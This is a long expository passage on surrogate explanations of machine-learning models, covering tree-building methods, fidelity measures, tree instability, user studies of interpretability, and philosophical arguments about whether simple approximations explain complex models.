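A small tree can reproduce the exclusive-or model exactly, but a greedy algorithm has no basis for starting it because neither possible first split reduces the error. The four possible inputs have outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 0, with a total squared error of 1 around their average of ½. Splitting them by either switch leaves one 0 and one 1 in each half, so the error is still 1. Splitting by one switch and then the other gives four leaves and no error.

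An algorithm that does not split when the gain is zero, such as Bastani and colleagues', would in principle stop at once and give the same answer for every input. TREPAN would keep splitting, because it stops only when a node's outputs are nearly all the same or the tree is full. In a random sample, the outputs rarely balance exactly, so most algorithms would find a small gain and split. But if the target model also has inputs that it ignores, one of those might have the largest gain by chance. The tree would then split first on an irrelevant input and have to repeat the whole exclusive-or pattern on both sides, which takes eight leaves instead of four.

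Optimal-tree methods avoid this by searching for the best complete tree within a size limit. They typically minimise the share of cases the tree gets wrong plus a penalty for each leaf. To save time, they discard groups of trees that they can prove are worse than one already found. The search used to be practical only for tiny problems, but *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on 109 real datasets, some with tens of thousands of cases. With the same limit of three, four or five questions per path, optimal trees were between 1.3 and 1.7 percentage points more accurate than CART's. Without a limit, CART was very slightly more accurate than optimal trees limited to five questions per path, but its trees were about five times as large.

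These datasets contained real outcomes, while a surrogate builder wants to match a model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the same solvers could build surrogates if the target model's outputs replaced the outcomes. An experiment by van der Linden and colleagues on made-up data comes closer to this situation, because the supply of cases was unlimited and the labels were noise-free, generated by trees with up to eight leaves. Given enough cases, both methods predicted the labels perfectly, but CART used 11 leaves on average and the optimal method used eight. More data did not remove the extra splits, and in an explanation each one would appear as a reason that the target model never used.

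Optimal methods are still slow when there are many inputs. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, found that greedy choices reduce accuracy most near the top of the tree and very little near the leaves. Their algorithm, SPLIT, searches all combinations of the first few questions and chooses the rest greedily. It was over 100 times faster than fully optimal methods, with almost no loss of accuracy. On exclusive-or, a full search over the first question would be enough, since a greedy second question then completes the tree. SPLIT needs yes-or-no inputs, so someone has to divide numbers such as temperature into ranges first. The near-optimal methods that *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (2026) compared with its own also worked only on inputs divided into ranges, and had an hour to run.

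### What a higher fidelity costs

Adding questions usually raises fidelity, but each new level can double the number of leaves. A tree with four questions per path has up to 16 leaves, and one with ten has up to 1,024. One person's path through the larger tree is only ten conditions long, so a deep tree may explain individual decisions tolerably well even when it is too large to read as a description of the whole model. Babbar and colleagues cite research linking fewer leaves to better comprehension, and one study in which people found deep trees easier to interpret than shallow trees with the same number of leaves. Limiting depth is therefore not necessarily the best way to make a tree readable.

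Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, showed how much a short tree can leave out. From a random forest that diagnosed severe depression using 88 questions, they extracted a tree that asked at most five. The tree agreed with the forest about 90% of the time, which could be useful for a quick screening. But in both of their real-world examples, where they had limited the depth of the trees, the forest's predictions still varied within leaves by more than chance would explain.

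Perfect fidelity is possible for tree ensembles such as random forests. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes an algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer that converts any such ensemble into the smallest single tree with exactly the same outputs. This is an exception to Rudin's claim that an explanation cannot have perfect fidelity to the original model. Páez uses that claim in *Axe the X in XAI* to argue that surrogates are always false. But the smallest exact tree may be far too big to read, and finding it can take an impractical amount of computing, so builders normally settle for an approximate tree and estimate its fidelity from a sample.

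That estimate can be misleading. Suppose a credit model refuses 90% of applicants. A "tree" with no questions that refuses everyone has a fidelity of 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is how often the surrogate and the target model agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Here both are 0.9, so κ is 0. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) requires a κ of at least 0.8 before it counts a surrogate as faithful, along with similar predicted probabilities and similar accuracy. (It uses "faithful" for something closer to fidelity, though it also includes a test based on intervening in the model.)

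High overall fidelity can also hide poor agreement on the cases that matter most. *NN2Rules* (2022) measures fidelity separately on the cases the target model gets wrong, since people often want explanations to find mistakes. *ReasonX* reports fidelity for each leaf. A tree that agrees with its target on 95% of cases might have one leaf where they agree on only 60%, and an applicant whose path ends there should know that.

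*NN2Rules* extracts rule lists, close relatives of trees made up of "if … then …" statements in which the first one that fits the case decides it. The bail tree described earlier is a simple rule list, because a "yes" to any question ends the process. The reader has to remember that the sixth rule applies only to cases the first five didn't cover, so a rule list can be harder to follow than a tree even though it looks easier. Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning which parts of an explanation applied to patients taking arthritis medication. With a rule list, 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on the matching question about a much larger tree, though this result comes from only one question.

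### Different trees from the same model

Suppose the temperature tree is limited to one question. Separating the coldest patient reduces the error as much as separating the hottest, so the question could be about either cold or fever. With one more patient at +2, it would be about fever, because separating the two feverish patients would give an R² of 0.48, while separating the cold one would give only 0.19. If the extra patient were at −2 instead, the question would be about cold, even though the target model is the same.

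In a larger tree, a different first question changes which cases reach every later node, so the rest of the tree may change too. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest and compared them in pairs. On average, 52% of corresponding nodes had the same question when each split used 2,000 sampled cases, and 67% did when each used 20,000. For an older extraction method, the figures were 22% and 25%. Bastani and colleagues also proved that their method settles on a single tree as the sample grows, provided that no two questions are ever exactly tied for best. They considered such ties very unlikely in practice, but near-ties can cause much of the same instability. The single tree is the one a greedy algorithm would build with unlimited data, and it may still match the target model poorly.

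Zhou and colleagues calculated how much data it takes to separate two close competitors. Their method samples n cases and tests whether the best question would probably win again in a new sample. If the test isn't convincing, it estimates the number of cases needed as

n′ = n × (z* / z)²

where z measures how clearly the best question won and z* is the value required. For example, if 1,000 cases give a z of 0.25 and the requirement is 1.28, the builder needs about 26,000 cases. Halving the gap between the two questions roughly quadruples the number.

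In a simulation, Zhou and colleagues extracted 100 trees from one forest at each of several limits on the number of cases sampled per node. All 100 trees had the same structure only when the limit was a million cases. The trees agreed with the forest about 95% of the time on average, and raising the limit hardly changed this, so checking fidelity alone would not have revealed that the structure depended on chance. For the depression forest, with up to 500,000 cases per split, 86 of 100 trees had the same structure. These results don't show what would happen if someone retrained the forest itself on different patients.

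Higher fidelity also doesn't guarantee more stable coefficients in a linear surrogate. *φ-Table* (2025) found that a linear surrogate for a model of California house prices had moderate fidelity but the least stable coefficients of any dataset tested. The surrogate for bike rentals had the lowest fidelity, yet its coefficients were fairly stable.

Even with unlimited sampling, several trees can fit equally well. Researchers use the term Rashomon set for all the trees whose error, including the penalty for size, is within a small margin of the lowest possible. The name comes from the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For the alcohol and sedative score, one tree with three leaves splits on alcohol first and gives everyone who hasn't drunk any a score of 0.5. It then splits the drinkers on sedatives, giving a score of 1 to those who haven't taken one and 5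 to those who have. Another tree splits on sedatives first and does the same with the drugs reversed. Both trees have an R² of 0.97.

The tree that starts with alcohol implies that a sedative makes no difference to someone who hasn't been drinking, and the tree that starts with sedatives implies that alcohol makes no difference to someone who hasn't taken a sedative. Both are wrong, because each drug adds 1 point on its own in the target model. A patient who has taken only a sedative would also get a different reason from each tree. A rule for breaking ties would make the builder's choice repeatable, but the patient still wouldn't know that an equally good tree leads to a different reason.

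Zhou and colleagues argue that the role of chance in determining a tree's questions matters less if the tree makes the decisions in place of the target model. The path through the tree is then how the decision was made. If the target model still makes the decisions, they want the tree to be reproducible before anyone treats it as an account of that model. Babbar and colleagues' faster search can also approximate the whole Rashomon set, so a builder could check whether a reason appears in most of the good trees or only in the one shown.

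## Whether people understand linear models and decision trees

Model builders limit the size of a decision tree, or the number of factors in a linear model, because they expect people to be able to follow a small model. In a textbook that Räz quotes, the statisticians Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman suggest that the tree diagram is popular among medical scientists "perhaps because it mimics the way that a doctor thinks". Finding out whether people understand a model requires asking them questions about it. Before 2025, researchers had done this with several thousand people, most of whom had no technical training. People predicted a linear model's output best when it had two factors and they could see the weights. They did worse with eight factors, and in other experiments many drew conclusions that the explanation didn't support.

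### Two different kinds of simplicity

For Räz, understanding a model means knowing what it outputs for different inputs. Someone who understands a model can predict how its output would change if an input changed, or roughly what the output will be without doing the calculation. Feeling that one understands the model is not enough, because other people have to be able to check that understanding.

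Linear models make it easy to predict the effect of changing an input because their weights are constant. A person who has tried one change knows the effect of the same change in every other case. Räz points out that only linear models have this property. Linear models are also easy to picture, at least with one input (a line) or two (a flat surface).

In a decision tree, unlike a linear model, the same change in an input can have different effects depending on where it starts. In the three-leaf tree for the temperature model, a rise from normal to one degree above normal changes nothing, but a rise from one degree to two takes the predicted score from ⅔ to 4. Someone who tried only the first change would learn nothing about the second. The reader has to look at the whole tree to see how its questions divide the cases into groups and what the output is for each group. This is manageable because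 a few yes-or-no answers describe each group. Even if there are dozens of inputs, the reader can ignore any that the tree doesn't use.

Räz concludes that no single mathematical property makes both linear models and decision trees interpretable. Small trees are generally neither linear nor monotonic, and their outputs change in jumps. When the inputs are continuous, the only functions that both kinds of model can express are constant functions, which give every case the same output. Räz calls these functions maximally interpretable. The flat line through the five temperatures is an example that anyone can understand, but its R² is 0.

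The third premise of the argument for familiar stand-ins is that linear models and trees resemble human reasoning. This therefore has to be tested separately for each type of model, because someone might be good at adding up factors but bad at following branches, or the reverse. Räz's analysis identifies what readers could use to understand each model, but it can't show whether they do.

### Predicting what a model will do

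In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested linear models on 3,800 people in four experiments. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. The conditions differed only in whether the model used two of these facts or all eight, and whether participants saw its weights or just its predictions. The model that used two facts added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. For ordinary apartments, both models gave the same predictions after rounding.

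The first experiment had 1,250 participants, 252 of whom had no model. After practising on ten apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict for each of 12 new ones. They then saw the prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two weights guessed the model's predictions most accurately. People who saw all eight weights guessed less accurately than people who saw none. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, but the second experiment, which had 750 participants and lower prices, gave the same result.

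Participants who saw all eight weights could have calculated the prediction exactly, but most presumably didn't. One of the weights may also have confused them, because the model subtracted money for each additional room, which a lay reader could easily take for a mistake. The weight was negative because the number of rooms was correlated with the number of bedrooms, which had its own weight. Hoffman's regressions had a similar problem with correlated cues.

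In a pilot study, participants who had seen the two-factor model's weights gave estimates for new apartments that were closer to its predictions, even before they saw those predictions. They seem to have remembered the weights and applied them to new cases, which Sokol and Flach would count as a sign of understanding.

Being able to predict the model didn't lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have been more accurate on average if they had simply copied the model. Yet people who saw the two weights strayed from its predictions about as far as people who saw an eight-factor model without weights. The third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, measured how far people moved towards the prediction after seeing it:

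weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is a person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the final estimate. Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.25. Weight of advice didn't differ significantly between the two groups either.

In the first experiment, people were more confident in the predictions of the two-factor model with visible weights than in those of the eight-factor model with hidden weights. The difference was a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and their estimates showed no matching difference. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

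Some studies compare trees with other ways of presenting the same conditions. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier experiment by Huysmans and colleagues that compared trees, written rules and decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions and their outcomes in a grid. The tables were significantly easier to understand. In Bastani and colleagues' study, more students answered correctly with a tree than with a rule list. Even if people do reason by applying rules, a tree may not be the easiest layout for them to follow.

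Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared decision trees and linear regressions with a random forest. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. The models predicted whether a student would fail or whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used the random forest, with or without SHAP values, and either a tree or a linear regression. They read about each model and then predicted its output for a new student or house.

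Participants did no better with the trees and linear regressions than with the random forest, and they rated the supposedly interpretable models as more confusing. But they could have guessed the random forest's answers without understanding it, because there were only two possible answers and every participant had seen which features mattered most to the model overall. A teacher could guess that a model would predict failure for a student with poor grades without following any of its steps. Bell and colleagues compare this to operating a television without knowing how it produces the picture, which is a reasonable defence of black boxes for some purposes. The results also suggest that the tree diagram and the linear formula added little to what these users could already guess.

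Bell and colleagues think the extra information overloaded people. About a third of the time, participants reported being confused, and in the education study, the confused participants made worse predictions than the others. That could also happen if people who struggle with the task report more confusion. Even confused participants did well with the random forest without SHAP values, which supports the overload explanation, but there were only 14 of them.

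### Noticing when a model is wrong

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people who can see how a model works notice when it makes a mistake. They used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The linear model added $700,000 to the predicted price for the second and third bathrooms. Most people would realise that a third bathroom is worth little in a home with one bedroom, but the model had no term for this interaction between bathrooms and bedrooms.

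In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, so their estimates stayed closer to the inflated prediction. People who had no model gave lower estimates than any group that had one. The results were less clear for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the weights estimated its price less accurately, but their estimates weren't significantly closer to the model's prediction.

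In the third experiment, participants estimated the price of every apartment before they knew there would be a model. Under this condition, seeing the model's weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only two-factor models, and some participants saw a warning in red that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when there was one.

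Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself, though "information overload" seems a strong term for two numbers. They also suspect that in the first two experiments, people who had worked out the model's inflated prediction were then influenced by their own figure. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which left out that step. Distraction seems more likely than another possibility, that a visible calculation makes its result look justified. If that were the reason, people should also have followed the transparent model more closely on ordinary apartments, and they didn't.

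The participants were lay people paid a small amount to price apartments. The researchers used the weights to find the model's weakness, because they could see that $350,000 per bathroom would give absurd prices for some apartments. Visible weights can evidently help someone who is looking for mistakes and knows how to read them. People in CK's position have a reason to look, but most haven't been trained to read weights.

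### The question at the top of the tree

Bell and colleagues also asked participants which feature was most important to the model overall. In both studies, participants did worst with the tree. Many who used it chose the feature in the tree's first question or one near the bottom, although they had read an explanation of feature importance that implied a different answer. Of the 84 people in the housing study who used a linear regression, 71 chose the same feature. The 76 who used a tree mostly split among three features, which were chosen by 30, 24 and 20 people.

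The feature in a decision tree's first question is often the most important, because a greedy algorithm puts the most useful single question at the top. But another feature may contribute more in total through several questions lower down. Choosing the first feature is then an understandable mistake, since every case passes through its question. A common measure of importance adds up how much each feature's questions reduce the Gini impurity.

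This measure can be misleading. In a tree for the exclusive-or model, the first question achieves nothing on its own, so the switch at the top gets an importance of 0 and the other switch gets all the importance. If the builder swaps the switches, the ranking reverses, even though the model's output depends on both switches in the same way. A person who chose the top switch would therefore be marked wrong based on a ranking that misrepresents the model.

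Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the question probably made people look less capable than they were. Participants saw one student or house, and some named the feature that mattered most for that case instead of for the model as a whole.

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, take the mistake as evidence that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for understanding. They distinguish procedural reasoning, which uses only the information people are given, from creative reasoning, which also takes background knowledge and some ingenuity. Following one case down a tree is procedural, but deciding which feature matters most is creative, because the reader has to know what "importance" means and that a feature's position in the tree doesn't determine it. The people in Bell and colleagues' study could already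 see every question in the tree, so showing them more of the model wouldn't have helped.

Tests of simulatability can miss this difference. A participant who traces a path correctly may still be unable to predict what would happen if an input changed, since the change can lead to a different branch. In an experiment that Xuan and colleagues describe, Lage and colleagues gave participants separate tasks in which they had to work out a model's output, check a given output, and predict the effect of a change.

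### Conclusions that the explanation doesn't support

Xuan and colleagues, whose group includes Sokol, tested how far people infer beyond the information in an explanation. They recruited 200 people in Britain, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. About half saw explanations of a logistic regression and half of a decision tree. Both models predicted the risk of chronic disease, the regression from seven medical measurements and the tree from three.

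Xuan and colleagues explained the simple models themselves rather than using them as surrogates for a complex model. Every explanation was therefore true of the model it described, so low fidelity can't account for any misunderstanding.

Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- the whole model, as a tree diagram or as an equation with a table of weights
- a ranking of the features by importance
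- a chart of how two features affected one patient's prediction
- a counterfactual, giving a change that would alter one patient's prediction

They judged two statements about each explanation as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled one statement and left the other open.

When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants were right 85% of the time with the chart, 68% with the ranking, 53% with the counterfactual and only 50% when they could see the whole model. Guessing at random among the three answers would be right 33% of the time. Results were similar for trees and regressions.

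They did even worse on statements that the explanation neither supported nor ruled out. Only 39% recognised that the counterfactual didn't show whether such a statement was true, and fewer did so for the other explanations. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it less than twice on average. Some may have felt that a quiz question ought to have a definite answer. If so, the results exaggerate how often people overinterpret explanations in ordinary life.

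People may also have relied on background knowledge. One of the open statements was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. The ranking gave only the importance of each feature, and a feature can be important whether it raises or lowers the risk. But many people know that diabetes is associated with high body weight, and they may have answered from that. Using such knowledge is usually right, and Sokol and Flach's account of explanation depends on it, but it can mislead people when a model departs from common knowledge. Bastani and colleagues' random forest, for example, predicted a higher risk of diabetes for younger patients within one group.

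Participants were partly right about which explanations were easy to understand. They rated the chart and the ranking as easier than the whole model and the counterfactual, and they answered more of the settled questions correctly with the chart and the ranking. Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the most likely to mislead them. The evidence comes mainly from the counterfactual, which led to fewer unsupported conclusions than the other three. The chart and the ranking didn't lead to significantly more of them than the whole model did.

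In the same study, people who saw explanations of the logistic regression were slightly more likely to recognise when a statement was open than people who saw explanations of the tree. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misread explanations of a model that looks easy. The difference is weak evidence that trees are more misleading in general, because it was only just statistically significant and the tree also used fewer measurements.

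On the settled statements, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. But on the open statements, people who drew an unsupported conclusion tended to be more confident than those who realised they couldn't draw one, and this difference was significant for the ranking and the whole model. Someone in CK's position who misread a list of weights in this way might see no reason to ask anything further.

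Other experiments also found that people's sense of understanding doesn't match their test results, though not always in the same direction. Xuan and colleagues describe a study by Cheng and colleagues in which showing people how a university admissions algorithm worked improved their measured understanding but didn't make them feel that they understood it better. Chromik and colleagues found that people overestimated how much they had learned from explanations of the kind that LIME and SHAP give.

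The best form of explanation may depend on what people need it for. Xuan and colleagues' participants found counterfactuals hard to understand and not detailed enough, but *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a comparison involving 286 people, reports benefits from them. It also tested decision trees, feature importance, probability scores, similar cases, explanations in ordinary language and no explanation. It examined how explanations affect people who work with an AI agent, while Xuan and colleagues tested what people could correctly conclude from an explanation. A counterfactual could help someone decide what to do next without teaching them much about the model.

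Xuan and colleagues recommend telling people what an explanation leaves out and combining different kinds of explanation. The red warning about unusual apartments shows that a specific caution can work, but someone has to know about the problem to write one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases. They also suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them the model, which doesn't require anyone to know in advance where the model will fail. Participants in the third experiment gave their own judgment first, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes.

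## Whether a familiar approximation explains the original model

Someone can understand a decision tree perfectly and still be wrong about the complex model it approximates. Those who argue for familiar surrogates must therefore show that a surrogate people accept also explains the original model. Critics say it doesn't, because every surrogate misdescribes the original somewhere. Most defenders agree that surrogates do this, but reply that scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false.

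### Familiarity and explanation

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about the role of familiarity in explanation. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) reports that some philosophers connect understanding with familiarity. On this view, an approximation or idealisation can explain something by resembling it. Carl Hempel and Michael Friedman rejected the idea that a feeling of familiarity makes an explanation sound.

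Hempel treated an explanation as a deduction. To explain why an oar looks bent in water, someone states the laws of refraction and the circumstances (a straight oar, partly under water) and derives the bent appearance from them. Rowers know the sight well, but their familiarity with it doesn't explain it, and the laws that do may be new to them. Friedman thought understanding comes from reducing the number of separate facts people have to accept. The laws of refraction do this because they also explain why a swimming pool looks shallower than it is.

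Hempel also required the statements in an explanation to be true. He called an account that meets every requirement except truth a potential explanation. CK was told that her credit score was based on equal weighting. If the real assessment worked differently, that account was at best a potential explanation.

Mattioli and colleagues want a formal link between a surrogate and the black box it stands in for. The link could be an isomorphism, which pairs up the parts of two structures so that the relations between the parts also match, or some weaker similarity. Without a link, they see no basis for saying that the explanation applies to the black box, and they note that most surrogates in use come with no rigorous guarantee of one.

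Unlike surrogates, formal methods such as abductive explanation look for a set of input values that guarantees the model's output whatever the other inputs are, and from which no value can be removed without losing that guarantee. In the alcohol and sedative model, only the presence of both drugs guarantees a score of 5. But such a set may not show how the model reaches its output. A last digit of 4 guarantees that the program that divides by two will answer "even", although that program never checks the digit. Similarity is an even weaker requirement unless someone specifies how the models must be similar, since any two models are similar in some respect.

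### The case against surrogates

Rudin (2018) writes in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong".

1. People use surrogates because they can't follow the target model.
2. If a surrogate matched the target model completely, nobody would need the target model, because the surrogate could make the decisions itself.
3. A surrogate that people use alongside the target model must therefore differ from it for some inputs.
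4. For those inputs, it misdescribes the target model.

Rudin adds that if a surrogate agrees with its target 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. People who don't know which ones are wrong can't trust the explanations, and so can't trust the target model either.

Step 3 is slightly too strong, because a company might keep using a random forest even after converting it into a single tree that matches it exactly. The practical point still holds, though, because a company with a tree small enough to read could use that tree to make its decisions instead.

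Rudin's example of a readable replacement is a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary tool with over 130 factors that the US justice system uses for the same purpose. Rudin thinks that simple models can usually match complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features. Where they can't, people still need some explanation of the complex model.

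Anyone who can run the target model can run it on the same case as the surrogate and see whether the outputs differ, so nobody has to give CK an explanation from a surrogate that disagrees with the decision about her. This easy check is missing from the argument about the tenth of cases where the surrogate's output is wrong. A surrogate can also get the output right but the reason wrong, which is a harder problem and one that Rudin also considers more important.

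Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history and never uses race. Both inputs are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race could still predict the model's outputs fairly accurately. A judge who took the surrogate as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the model predicts someone's arrest because they are black. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates summaries of predictions, or trends, instead of explanations.

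In 2021, Babic and colleagues argued that an explanation added after the fact is unlikely to help people understand a black box, and probably leaves them with a false impression that they understand it better. They called this "ersatz understanding". Their argument depends on the premise that people can't learn much about a model from another one that works differently and doesn't always match it. Most defenders of surrogates attack this premise.

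Some experimental evidence supports the worry about false impressions. Lakkaraju and Bastani found in 2020 that surrogates that looked accurate could lead people to trust a model that was unfit for use. High fidelity doesn't prevent this, because fidelity measures how closely a surrogate matches the model's outputs, and a model can be unfit because of what it relies on to produce them.

### Idealisation and deception

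One philosophical defence of surrogates compares them with idealised models in science, such as the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up no space and never attracted each other. The van der Waals equation corrects both falsehoods, using a number a for the attraction and a number b for the size of the molecules:

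(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation give pressures that differ by less than 1%. In a 0.25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 60% higher than the van der Waals equation does. A student who learns only the ideal gas law still learns something true about gases, and a chemist who knows when it becomes inaccurate can use it safely.

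According to this defence, LIME misrepresents a neural network in a useful way, as the gas law misrepresents a gas. Its linear models are simple enough to read, and readers can ignore any input with a weight of zero, much as chemists using the gas law ignore the attraction between molecules. LIME also focuses on small changes to one case, which are the changes a loan applicant has some chance of making.

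The comparison works for the classifier that sorted messages about Christianity and atheism, because the header words on LIME's list were enough reason to distrust it, whether or not it added up words. The comparison fails for the exclusive-or model, where the best linear fit gives both switches a weight of zero. Chemists set the attraction between molecules to zero because they know it makes little difference at low pressure, but the zeros in the linear fit come from large effects that cancel out.

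The defence is only that surrogates can provide understanding in principle. It includes the concession that successful idealisations may be rare at present, since LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features mattered most to a decision. Another part of the defence is that scientists are in much the same position, because they have to study evolution or the climate through imperfect models. But a biologist can't rerun the evolution of vampire bats with one detail changed, while people who build surrogates can usually run the target model easily on almost any input, so they have less excuse for not knowing where the surrogate breaks down.

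In 2024, the philosopher Emily Sullivan proposed a way to separate idealisation from deception. She argued that falsehood alone doesn't make an explanation bad, because scientists deliberately distort things with good results. In her view, researchers should instead ask whether a particular distortion can be part of a successful idealisation. She found that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations often don't meet this standard, and she suggested how to improve them.

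Whether a distortion is acceptable depends partly on what people want to do with the explanation. In the linear fit to the alcohol and sedative model, alcohol adds 2.5 points of risk. That figure is exactly right for a hospital that wants to know how much risk alcohol adds on average, if half its drinkers and half its non-drinkers have taken a sedative. But it would badly mislead a patient who has taken a sedative and is deciding whether to drink, because for that patient alcohol adds 4 points. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) similarly concludes that the right method depends on the model, the data and the user's aims, and warns that a simple surrogate may misrepresent a strongly non-linear model.

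### Toy models as tools

Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, defends small trees and rule lists as surrogates but denies that they are idealisations in either of the usual senses. In the first sense, scientists simplify a calculation because the full version is too hard for now, and they expect to restore the details later. Restoring all the details to a surrogate would only turn it back into the target model. In the second sense, scientists keep only the causes that made a difference. A surrogate can't be assumed to isolate those causes, because several equally accurate surrogates may use different features.

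Páez compares surrogates with toy models, which are extremely simple scientific models that nobody takes literally. He thinks surrogates are valuable for what people can do with them. In his view, a decision tree gives someone some understanding of the target model if it helps them use the model, predict how it would respond to changes and get what they need from it. He requires that the surrogate approximate the target's performance reasonably well and that experiments with users show people can interpret it.

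His main example is Bastani and colleagues' diabetes tree, which worked well for people who could check it. When the tree linked nail infections to a lower predicted risk, the researchers could look for the same pattern in the random forest it approximated.

Páez expects patients to benefit too, since the tree shows that lower cholesterol combined with less smoking can change a patient's classification. But this use is riskier because the forest learned correlations, and Páez acknowledges that a surrogate doesn't supply the missing information about causes. Using the tree as health advice would also imply that patients should catch a nail infection. A patient who stops smoking because of the tree will probably be healthier, but only because that choice agrees with what doctors already know.

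Experiments on interpretability usually test whether people can answer questions about the surrogate. By Páez's standard, researchers should test whether people who have seen the surrogate can answer questions about the target model, including what it would do if an input changed. This test is more urgent because two surrogate trees with the same fidelity can lead to different advice for the same person.

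Páez's other two examples are not strictly surrogates. One is a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It used only their age and whether they had previously failed to appear in court, but its decisions were as good as those of random forests trained on 64 features. The researchers fitted the checklist to records of real cases, not to the forests' outputs. Two models that are each right in 80% of cases could disagree on up to 40% of them, so equal accuracy doesn't make one a good description of the other. The checklist is better evidence for Rudin's view that a simple model can sometimes replace a complex one.

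Páez argues only that people can gain some understanding from toy models. He says these models aim at neither prediction nor explanation, at least if an explanation has to be true. So even if he is right, his argument doesn't establish that a surrogate explains its target.

### Knowing where an approximation stops working

Newtonian physics is good enough for building bridges, but satellite navigation would be inaccurate if engineers ignored general relativity. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, use this comparison to argue that surrogates are more like scientific models than everyday explanations. An expert who knows where a surrogate is reliable can use it to answer "what if" questions. They write that a surrogate is at best incomprehensible and at worst misleading to someone who doesn't know its limits.

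They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who divided a model's properties into those known to match the thing it represents, those known not to match, and those nobody has checked. Take the line fitted to the temperature model between one and two degrees above normal, which rises by 3 points per degree. The rise between those two temperatures is a match. The line's prediction of −8 for a patient two degrees below normal is a mismatch. Its prediction for three degrees above normal is unknown until someone runs the target model there. (The line predicts 7, and the model returns 9.)

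With that information, a nurse could use the line safely for a patient with a mild fever. A patient who heard only that "each extra degree adds 3 points" could not tell that this is false for someone who is too cold. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that researchers generally avoid testing how far their approximations apply, so people often receive the line without being told where it applies.

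*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a more exact way to describe what a surrogate is good for. Builders first list the questions about cause and effect that an explanation should answer, and how often each is likely to come up. They then choose a family of possible explanations, such as straight lines or trees, and a measure of error. The score of an explanation e is

L(e) = average of D(e's answer to q, the target model's answer to q)

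where q is a question from the list and D measures how far apart two answers are. If even the best explanation in the family has a large error, the family is wrong for those questions.

Suppose a surrogate is used to predict how much the model's risk score changes when a patient's temperature rises by one degree, starting from two degrees below normal, one below, normal and one above. The actual changes are −3, −1, +1 and +3. A straight line predicts the same change from every starting temperature, so its average error is at least 2. The tree with three leaves predicts −3⅓, 0, 0 and +3⅓, for an average error of ⅔. But if only the change from one degree above normal matters, a line with a slope of 3 is exactly right, and the tree is off by ⅓. Whether a surrogate explains the model therefore depends on which changes it needs to predict.

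*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) starts from constructive empiricism, the view that a good scientific theory must agree with all available observations but needn't be true about anything beyond them. It requires a surrogate to reproduce every recorded output of the target model. This is stricter than the usual practice of tolerating some error, but the paper doesn't guarantee a match on untried inputs or claim that the surrogate shows the target's real reasoning.

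The requirement is useful for an auditor who keeps adding records, because one mismatch is enough to show that the surrogate needs revising. It is less useful when there are few records, because a wrong surrogate can easily match them all. If the only recorded temperatures are one and two degrees above normal, a straight line through those two points passes, and so does the true formula. By design, the requirement also doesn't test faithfulness, so meeting it isn't evidence that a surrogate shows how the target model reached its output.

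### Whether reasons are enough to justify a decision

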